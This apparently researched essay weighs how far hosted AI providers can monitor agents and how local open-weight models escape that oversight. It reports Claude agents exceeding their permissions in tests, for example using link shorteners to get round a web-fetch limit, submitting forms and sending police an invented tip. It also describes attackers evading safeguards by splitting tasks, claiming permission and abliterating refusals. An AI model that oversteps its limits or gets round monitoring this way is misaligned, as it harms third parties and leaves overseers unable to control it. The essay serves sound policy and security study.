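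Epoch used 4-bit weights to decide which models fit, but took their scores from public sources that generally test the released model, so its estimate also leaves out any loss from rounding. The scores came mainly from questions and chat rather than agent tasks. The estimate's short context matters less than it did, since Qwen 3.8 27B needs 4.3 gigabytes of cache for 65,536 tokens, whereas Epoch allowed about 7 gigabytes for 8,000.

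Qwen compared its 27-billion-parameter model from August 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. The Qwen model scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks (61.7 to 53.4), but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (73.0 to 78.2) and on writing whole code repositories (42.3 to 47.6). These results are roughly consistent with a lag of six months or a little more on agent tasks.

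That check relies on the developer's own figures and on benchmarks that were already familiar when the model came out. Results like GLM-5.2's 5.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 suggest that the lag is longer on new and difficult tasks. Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show how much it affects the user, which depends on the task. A model that is six months behind gets a few more answers wrong on a quiz, but on a long job it may fail to produce any result.

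### What daily users find

People who use local agents every day disagree less than their headlines suggest. Boykis's personal impression is that Gemma 4 on her Mac has about 75% of the "accuracy/speed" of the strongest models, and she describes her tasks as nothing groundbreaking. Gerganov also uses local agents for "small mundane tasks".

In November, Willison read a paper showing that hosted models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could interpret the raw weights of a small machine-learning model written out as text. He tried one of the paper's examples with Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop, and it could do it too. One example is little evidence of how often Qwen would succeed, but it shows that a local model can do more than routine tasks.

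Ellis gives the most detailed account of where a local model stops being useful. He rejects the common claim that Qwen 3.6 27B is "near-Opus level", which is based on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen scores 77.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6. That benchmark uses Python projects, while his company writes distributed systems in Go. When his team tried the model for code review, it reported concurrency bugs that didn't exist.

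It works well for him on bounded jobs with private data. When he gave it a customer's usage records, it helped him find that the customer had been paying for only a fifth to a quarter of what it used. He checks such work closely because an earlier version once read 27.3K as 273,000. He also finds local models good at reading and explaining code that they couldn't have written.

The scope of a request made a large difference. He asked an earlier Qwen model, running with 4-bit weights on an RTX 3090, to explore his machine "from every angle" and write a forensic report. The model opened one file after another until its context was full, then began to invent file names. When he asked it to take a quick look around and say who used the machine and for what, it wrote a clear report.

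Ellis later moved to a card that cost about $12,000, with 8-bit weights and an unquantized cache, and the loops continued. When asked for new commands to add to a program, Qwen repeated the same five suggestions for half an hour. Lower precision can't be the main cause of these loops. The settings may be partly responsible, since Ellis noticed more looping after he turned reasoning on. A colleague also saw the model get stuck at the limit of its ability without asking for help. Ellis still gives most of his programming to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which he can leave to work alone.

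## What a provider can see, and what a local agent takes out of view

When Ellis gives a job to Claude, the harness sends the context to Anthropic's servers at each step, so Anthropic receives his request, every file the agent opens, every command it writes and the output of each command. When he gives the same job to Qwen on his own graphics card, that text stays on his hardware.

Even a hosted provider sees only what enters the context, not the files the agent never opened or what Ellis does with the finished code.

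### The parts of provider monitoring

The provider's most basic record is the account, which links each request to a customer through an email address, a payment card or a contract. The provider can therefore tell that a thousand requests came from the same account. The link to the customer is imperfect because people can use false names or open several accounts.

A provider can also store the text of prompts and answers, including tool calls, even when the tool runs on a machine the provider can't reach. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that chatbots frequently store users' messages indefinitely.

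Automated classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check the text as it passes through and flag or block a request or an answer. They can act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's internal tests, which looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags such an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

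Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They slow down anyone who needs a large volume, but customers can get around them by spreading requests over many accounts. Rescorla gives the example of distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another's. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million such exchanges to Moonshot AI, and says Chinese laboratories hid their requests behind proxy networks and mixed them with legitimate ones. OpenAI was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, so even millions of requests are hard to spot in a large provider's normal traffic.

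If a provider decides that a customer is doing harm, it can ban the account. It can also change or withdraw the models it serves, whereas nobody can withdraw a model file from laptops that already hold it. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that Anthropic moved Fable 5 users to a different model if it suspected misuse. Days after releasing Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, Anthropic shut off access to both because the US government had put export controls on them.

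Finally, a provider can search old logs for something it didn't know to look for at the time, but only if it kept the text.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case with most of these parts. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

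The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate on its own. A classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Far more text went into the model than came out, a sign that it was sorting through stolen data instead of explaining things to a reader. The work also continued across sessions for several days.

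Anthropic first detected the operation in mid-September, then spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

The company doesn't list the records it used, but its actions imply what they were. It needed account records to connect the sessions and to know which accounts to ban. It needed the time of each request to measure the pace. It also had to identify the victims to warn them, probably from the stored text of prompts and tool calls.

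The detection came too late to stop a handful of intrusions. Anthropic also notes that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would have missed anything the group did with another model.

If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, they would have held these records themselves. The victims' logs would still have shown the scans and logins, but nobody could have connected 30 separate attacks by looking at one customer's account.

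Anthropic's monitoring has found many other cases. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, for which Malpedia, a library of malware research, lists 37 group labels similar to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the espionage group.

### The review of October 2026

In the second case, agents did things nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or a fee that protected some data, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the actions had minimal impact.

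*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases in a transcript review that began in July. Anthropic first checked tests of hacking ability, in which the model was supposed to have no internet access, and then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

For this review, Anthropic needed full transcripts, including the web addresses Claude visited and the text it entered into forms, and a way to search them. It didn't need customer accounts, rate limits or bans, because it was running the agents itself. Someone who runs a local agent and wants to know what it did last month is in the same position, and can do the same kind of review if the harness saved the sessions, as Pi did for Willison.

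Reviewing logs is harder than keeping them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search for more serious cases, in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

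It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

The January incident had therefore been in the company's records for about seven months before anyone saw it. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading them. Few home users could answer the same questions well.

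It is also unclear how much the October review missed. Rijo points out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. The company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

### Who holds each part

The table compares three ways to run a model. In the middle column, a company other than the developer runs an open-weight model and sells access to it.

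| Part of monitoring | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model on a rented service | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Provider | Hosting company | None needed |
| Stored prompts and tool calls | Provider | Hosting company, if it keeps them | User or employer, if the harness saves them |
| Automated classifiers | Provider | Hosting company, if it runs any | User or employer, if they install one |
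| Rate limits | Provider | Hosting company | None, apart from the speed of the hardware |
| Bans | Provider | Hosting company, but the customer can take the same model elsewhere | None |
| Changes to the served model | Provider | Hosting company, but the original weights remain available | Whoever controls the machine |
| Later review of logs | Provider | Hosting company, if it kept the text | User or employer, if they kept the text |

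Every part of monitoring can still exist on a rented service, but the model's developer controls none of it. Hosting companies differ in how much they monitor. If a customer rents a whole server and installs the runtime on it, the hosting company knows who pays and can switch the machine off, but it doesn't normally receive the prompts.

A local model has no built-in rate limit, but the hardware imposes one. The Lenovo laptop in Microsoft's article averaged fewer than two requests a minute, whereas the espionage group at its peak often sent several per second. Someone with more or faster machines could send more.

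A model's training to refuse harmful requests is separate from monitoring and is part of the downloaded weights, so a local Qwen or Gemma model will still refuse some requests. But Rescorla notes that users of open models can leave out the developer's filters and also retrain the model to stop refusing, usually with little loss of ability.

### What is still visible around a local agent

"No provider sees it" doesn't mean that nobody can see it. Suppose an employee uses a local agent on a work laptop to find a supplier and fill in the supplier's contact form. Several parties could learn something about the job:

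- **The download site** can record which account or internet address fetched the model file, and when. It learns nothing about later use, and people can pass copies to each other.
- **The makers of the runtime and the harness** may collect usage data, depending on the product and its settings. llama.cpp's source code is public, so anyone can check what it sends. With other software, a user can watch for outgoing connections.
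- **The search company** receives the agent's queries. Any other hosted tool receives the arguments of the calls it handles.
- **The employer** can read the saved sessions if it controls the laptop. If staff share a model on an office workstation, as at Caktus, the employer can log every request and in effect becomes the provider.
- **The office network or internet provider** can see which sites the laptop contacts and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the contents. Requests from the harness to a runtime on the same laptop never cross the network.
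- **The supplier** receives the form and the internet address it came from.

Only the employee and perhaps the employer can see the prompt and the model's reasoning. Other parties each see only part of the activity, and no single company can put the parts together as Anthropic did with the espionage accounts.

Download sites are better evidence of which models are available than of how people use them. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports on "abliteration", a method that alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Anyone can find models altered this way on Hugging Face. A researcher can count them, but the count doesn't show whether someone downloaded a model for a safety study, a novel with violent scenes or a fraud.

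The systems that an agent acts on are often the best place to notice a problem, because an action has to reach them to have any effect. In the October case, the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services, contacted Anthropic. The Philadelphia police also disclosed that Claude had sent them an invented tip. But these organisations can see only the action and where it came from. If the agent had been running on someone's laptop, the operator of da.gd might have had only a home internet address to report.

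An agent that works offline on files already on the disk sends nothing to a search company, a website or a network, so only someone with access to the computer can find out what it did.

Whether the remaining records are enough depends on who is at fault. If an agent deletes the wrong folder or submits the wrong form, its user wants to know and has the best evidence, as long as the sessions were saved. A user who intends harm can turn off logging or delete the files, and someone else then has to catch the harm from outside, without the prompts. How much this helps attackers also depends on whether they have a model that is good enough for the job.

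### Local models that strangers can reach

Some people who run a model on their own machine let strangers use it, usually without meaning to. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, describes a search by two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, for Ollama servers that answered requests from the public internet.

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting, for example to use the model from another device, can open Ollama to the whole internet with no password. Researchers found 175,108 hosts exposed this way, in 130 countries, in 293 days of scanning.

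That is a total for the whole period, and far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations. Some home machines may also appear more than once if their internet addresses changed during the scan. According to TechInformed, Cisco found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The gap between these counts shows that the result depends heavily on the method and length of the search.

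Many of the hosts resembled typical set-ups for local agents. Q4_K_M files appeared on 48% of them, and the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. But about a third of the hosts were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, so they weren't home machines.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that the systems can run code and reach other software, and considers it the most serious risk in the study. However, if a model on an exposed server answers a stranger's request with a tool call, the call goes back to the stranger's harness, not the owner's. The owner's files are at risk only if the owner has also exposed a program that runs tools. The scan doesn't show how many of these models are part of a working agent.

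The researchers could also read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). That is about 2% of all the models observed (0.25 × 0.075 = 0.019). The true share could be higher or lower, because the visible prompts weren't a random sample. A harness also usually sends its own instructions with each request, and a scan can't see those.

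At least 201 hosts had a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training. That is clearer evidence of intent, but the researchers didn't see what anyone then asked the model to do.

The scan could find only servers that responded to requests from the public internet, which a laptop with Ollama's default settings doesn't do. Nobody knows how many such laptops there are, so the study can't show what share of local models are exposed. It also covered only Ollama, not LM Studio, llama.cpp or vLLM.

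The owners probably differ as well. A law firm that runs a model locally to protect its clients has good reason to keep the server closed, and so does a criminal who wants to avoid attention. The 7.5% could therefore be too high or too low for private machines. The scan also predates the releases that made local coding agents practical. It took place in 2025, when Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common model families.

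The study does show that an exposed server can have even less oversight than a private one. Strangers can use it without an account, a bill or a usage log, and the owner may not know they are there. A cloud company can shut down a server in its data centre, but SentinelLABS notes that there is often no such option for a home network. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts.

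### What the provider doesn't learn

The records that helped Anthropic stop the espionage group are the same kind that providers hold about everyone who uses a hosted model, including patients and clients. According to Rescorla, the company can misuse this data, thieves can steal it, or a court can order the company to hand it over. A court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its lawsuit with the *New York Times*. Users have to trust what a provider says it does with their data because they can't check.

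AI services also receive more information than earlier online services did. Banks often email customers that a statement is ready but make them log in to read it, so the email company never sees the statement. An agent that helps with someone's finances has to read it. Similarly, a video-call company only carries the conversation between a patient and a doctor, but a chatbot that gives medical advice has to process what the patient tells it.

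With a local model, the provider has no prompts to misuse, lose or hand over. In a doctor's or lawyer's office, a local model therefore also protects patients or clients, who may not know that the office uses AI. A provider has no legitimate reason to see most of what it could read, so it would be wrong to treat every private prompt as a gap in security.

Running the model locally doesn't always protect the person whose data is at stake. Rescorla's example is a service that records medical appointments and writes them up. Even if the service runs the model on its own computers, the service and the company that stores the health records still receive what the patient said. The patient's only gain is that the model's developer doesn't receive it.

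Privacy also conflicts with the user's own monitoring. A clinic that saves every agent session can find out later what went wrong, but the saved files will be full of patients' details. The clinic then has to protect the files, decide how long to keep them, and possibly produce them in court.

Some companies try to offer the same privacy on hosted models. Apple and Meta run some AI requests on hardware that lets a user's device check which software is running, mainly to keep personal data from leaking. Rescorla warns that most commercial systems of this kind can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the machines. When the protection works, the company can't read the prompts or search them later, but it can still keep accounts, limit requests and ban customers.

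## Whether unmonitored local agents add danger

A clinic can keep its patients' details away from AI companies by running a model locally, and a criminal can hide an attack from them in the same way. Resilience's *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026) makes the fullest case that this is a serious new danger. Its argument has four premises:

1. A model that fits on a laptop is capable enough to help an attacker.
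2. Retries on a home machine cost almost nothing, so an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again.
3. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the files.
4. Monitoring by providers now stops or deters some attackers, and a local model lets them avoid it.

Resilience concludes that attacks will become more frequent. It sells cyber insurance, so it benefits when companies expect more attacks. It also says AI still adds to its customers' losses mainly by speeding up social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access).

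Even if all four premises are true, local agents account only for the danger they add beyond existing tools. An attacker can already use a hosted model under a false name, rent a server to run a large open-weight model, or use ordinary hacking software.

### Whether a laptop model is capable enough

Resilience's main evidence of capability is a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. It credits this score to the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, but Artificial Analysis tests hosted versions of the model. The index measures general agent work, not hacking.

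The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, directly tests models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models did about as well as the strongest closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. AISI also has a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as the older Opus 4.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives averages of 11 steps for GLM-5.2, 17 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the strongest US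 models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

None of these open models fits on a laptop. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes running a private copy of GLM-5.2 on eight NVIDIA H200 server cards. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a gaming card are up to 12 months behind the frontier. If the lag is 12 months, today's best laptop models would be near Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But that estimate is based mainly on questions and chat. Running Qwen 3.8 27B on AISI's simulated network would be a much better test.

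Other testers have tried models of about that size on smaller tasks. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) gave six self-hosted models eight challenges on a practice website with deliberate security holes. Five of the models had 24 to 32 billion parameters. With 100 attempts at each challenge, the models' pass rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%, and Gemma 4 31B had the highest. All six models had prior knowledge of the website, which probably helped.

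By contrast, Qwen3.5 27B failed all 256 attempts at three tasks that involved extracting data from a database piece by piece, with each step depending on the last. McGrath's harness kept no notes and allowed only 8,192 tokens of context, so a better harness might have helped.

*How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) used a fuller harness and a version of Qwen 3.8 27B that no longer refuses requests, running on one graphics card. The models looked for flaws in web applications, and a flaw counted only if GPT-5.5 could reproduce it. The table shows some of the results.

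| Model | Confirmed flaws | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 135 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, refusals removed | 45 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 12 |

Qwen found as many flaws as GPT-5.5, at about $1.14 per flaw, but fewer than half as many serious ones. Veiseh explains that serious flaws usually require an attacker to combine several weaknesses over a long session. His company, MindFort, sells a competing security agent, so it gains from showing that a raw open model isn't enough. GLM-5.2's low total also suggests that the harness suited some models better than others.

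An older result supports the same conclusion. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a 25% success rate for Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 40 professional-level hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. Comparable open models, including the much larger gpt-oss-120b, scored between 17% and 27%.

A laptop model can find simple flaws cheaply but is poor at carrying out a whole attack. It should help skilled attackers more than novices, because skilled attackers can plan the attack themselves, give the model short jobs and notice when it is wrong. Similarly, Uren writes in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models in general speed up expert users but can't yet run completely automated campaigns on request.

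### Whether retries make up for low reliability

Resilience argues that a low success rate is no protection if an attacker can leave an agent running overnight and try a thousand times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to in 1,000. McGrath's tests can't rule out such a rate, since such a model would still fail 100 attempts in a row 37% of the time.

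The formula fails when the same weakness causes every failure. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts against one-fifth of its targets and can never succeed against the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts an 87% chance of success after 100 attempts. But the model can never get into more than 20% of the targets. McGrath saw this kind of failure in the two weakest models, which often kept sending variations of a failed request until they ran out of turns.

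Time also limits how many long attempts one laptop can make. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on its simulated network. The Lenovo laptop in Microsoft's article processed about 2.3 million tokens in 33 minutes, mostly by reusing its cache. At that rate, a run that used the full allowance would take about a day, and a thousand would take almost three years. A thousand one-minute attempts would take about 17 hours.

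The target may also notice failed attempts. Repeated failed logins can lock an account or set off an alarm, and the target can then fix the weakness. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even results from it may overstate how well models would do against a well-defended company.

Retries help most when the target can't see them, for example when an agent searches a downloaded copy of a program for flaws. They also help with fraud, where a failed attempt is often a message that someone ignores. A small model can write such messages without a long chain of tool calls. Given Resilience's figures on social engineering, fraud may be a more immediate use for criminals than automated break-ins.

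### Removing safeguards and recalling files

The claim about safeguards has the strongest support. For example, the altered Qwen model that MindFort tested was on Hugging Face within two weeks of the original's release.

Some open models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers of hosted models can fix such problems for every user at once.

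The claim about recalling a released model is also sound. Resilience reports three million downloads of Qwen 3.8 27B in three days. There may be far fewer users than that, since one person or automated system can download a file many times, but a single surviving copy is enough to spread the model again.

### Whether quantization weakens refusals

An attacker who wants a model that never refuses can download one, so it makes little difference to them if quantization accidentally weakens refusals. It matters more to ordinary users, who may assume that a 4-bit version refuses the same requests as the model its developer tested.

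*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the 16-bit originals. One test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The other checked whether a model would continue a harmful reply that the tester had started. The table shows the change in compliance rate in the two cases where Kaya found an effect.

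| 4-bit method | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MLX default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | unusable file | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

With the default method, Qwen continued harmful replies more often (24.2% of the time instead of 18.0%), while Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8% instead of 45.0%). Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model. Neither did any 8-bit file after Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons.

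Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have these effects, by replacing the real rounding errors with shuffled ones or random noise in six versions of each model. On average, compliance rose by 0.4 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Llama, changes that chance could explain. The effects therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs from file to file.

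Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger effects in some files. In 7 of 11 AWQ and GPTQ files, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B. The refusal rate changed by less than 3 points across six Q4_K_M files and by 16 points in one 2-bit file.

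The two studies even disagree about the direction of the effect in Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ. Kadadekar's quantized model refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied slightly less often than the original. The studies used different prompts and quantized the model separately, so both results could be right.

Q4_K_M looks like the safest 4-bit choice so far, but the largest models in these studies had about 7 billion parameters. Both studies tested only chat replies, so they don't show whether quantization makes an agent more likely to make a harmful tool call.

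### What monitoring stops

Anthropic's monitoring ended the espionage campaign of September 2025, but only after the attackers had broken into a handful of organisations. Saxe argues that monitoring also deters attackers, because a hosted provider's logs can later reveal their methods and targets. That is plausible, but he does not measure how many attackers it has deterred.

Other cases show how much monitoring can miss. Uren describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to have permission and often gave vague instructions, leaving Claude to work out the details. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that attackers could usually get a model to comply just by saying they were allowed to do the work.

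The hacker in Uren's account had little skill but gained a lot from AI. Uren thinks a local Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same level of automation. McGrath's results cast doubt on this, because the hacker needed the model to plan and carry out long attacks, and small models are weakest at that kind of work. For now, a novice may gain more from a strong hosted model with imperfect safeguards than from a weaker local model with none.

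Criminals also use hosted models even when they claim not to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit that its sellers advertised as private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. A provider that discovers such use can close the accounts behind it.

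### Recorded attacks with local models

Few public reports establish that an attacker used a local model. An early apparent example was PromptLock, ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) that the security company ESET found in August 2025. It used gpt-oss-20b to write its own scripts and, according to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, ran the model locally through Ollama. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. It therefore showed that such malware could work, but not that criminals were using it.

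The best evidence for the danger comes from *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026. Acronis investigated one operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for or exploit security flaws, and Chinese open-source models refused too. The operator then turned to local models with their refusals removed.

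These models were less effective, and the available hardware limited them. They made many mistakes and produced more data than the operator could easily handle. The agents ignored a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

The operator still broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that the authorities identified three suspects, detained two and are investigating whether the data went to funeral homes.

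In this case, refusals by other models led the attacker to use weaker tools, and local models let the attacks continue. The local models' share of the damage is harder to determine because the attacker also used ready-made open-source security-testing software.

Some attackers use models on other people's machines. Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server and captured the full instructions of an attack agent. The agent was instructed to find new targets, steal passwords and data, and install cryptocurrency-mining software (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

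The owner of such a server pays for the computing, and the attackers avoid the bans a provider would impose. Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so this case shows what the attackers intended but not how well a hijacked laptop model would have performed. The attackers also take a risk, since whoever runs the server can read everything they send.

Reports that an attacker used "open-source AI" don't show where the model ran. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models against Taiwan's government. According to SC Media, the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. A large model on a server could have done this as easily as a local one, so the attack isn't evidence about the danger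 of agents on laptops.

Resilience's own examples have the same problem, because they support the claim that AI can automate an attack but don't show that a 17-gigabyte model can. Resilience describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that ran without a human operator and corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, but doesn't identify the model or say where the model ran. It also cites OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal training and tests, but those agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

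### Responses and their limits

Before releasing a model, developers can remove dangerous material from its training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The model may have stayed good at hacking because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Someone with the model's weights could also train it on the removed material.

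Governments can test a model before its weights become public. The UK and US institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights. They found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. Such a test can warn defenders but doesn't stop the release. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models doesn't appear to cover open models.

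Tests on small models are harder to organise because there are so many versions, and a safe result for the original doesn't cover altered copies. Developers may also reason that a new model is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than those already available. Meta's report on Code World Model makes this kind of comparison, which is a sensible way to estimate how much danger one release adds. But a series of slightly improved models can each pass while the overall danger grows.

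Protecting the targets works whatever model an attacker uses. Uren argues that governments should put more effort into this than into keeping dangerous models away from criminals, which he considers impossible. This approach is limited by how quickly targets can adapt. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

People who run Ollama or a similar server can quickly and easily keep it off the public internet or require a password. This would deny attackers the free, anonymous computing they sought from Symantec's decoy, but it would not affect attackers who run models on their own hardware.

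Defenders can use the same models. Saxe wants security teams and the companies that supply them to have access to the strongest ones, even if attackers sometimes get access too. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during that attack.

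Small local models suit part of this work well, because a company can run one on private code without sending the code to anyone, and at around a dollar per flaw it can afford to search often. The flaws that Qwen 3.8 27B found in MindFort's test are also the ones an attacker with the same laptop would be most likely to find. But an organisation without enough staff to install repairs gains little from finding more flaws.
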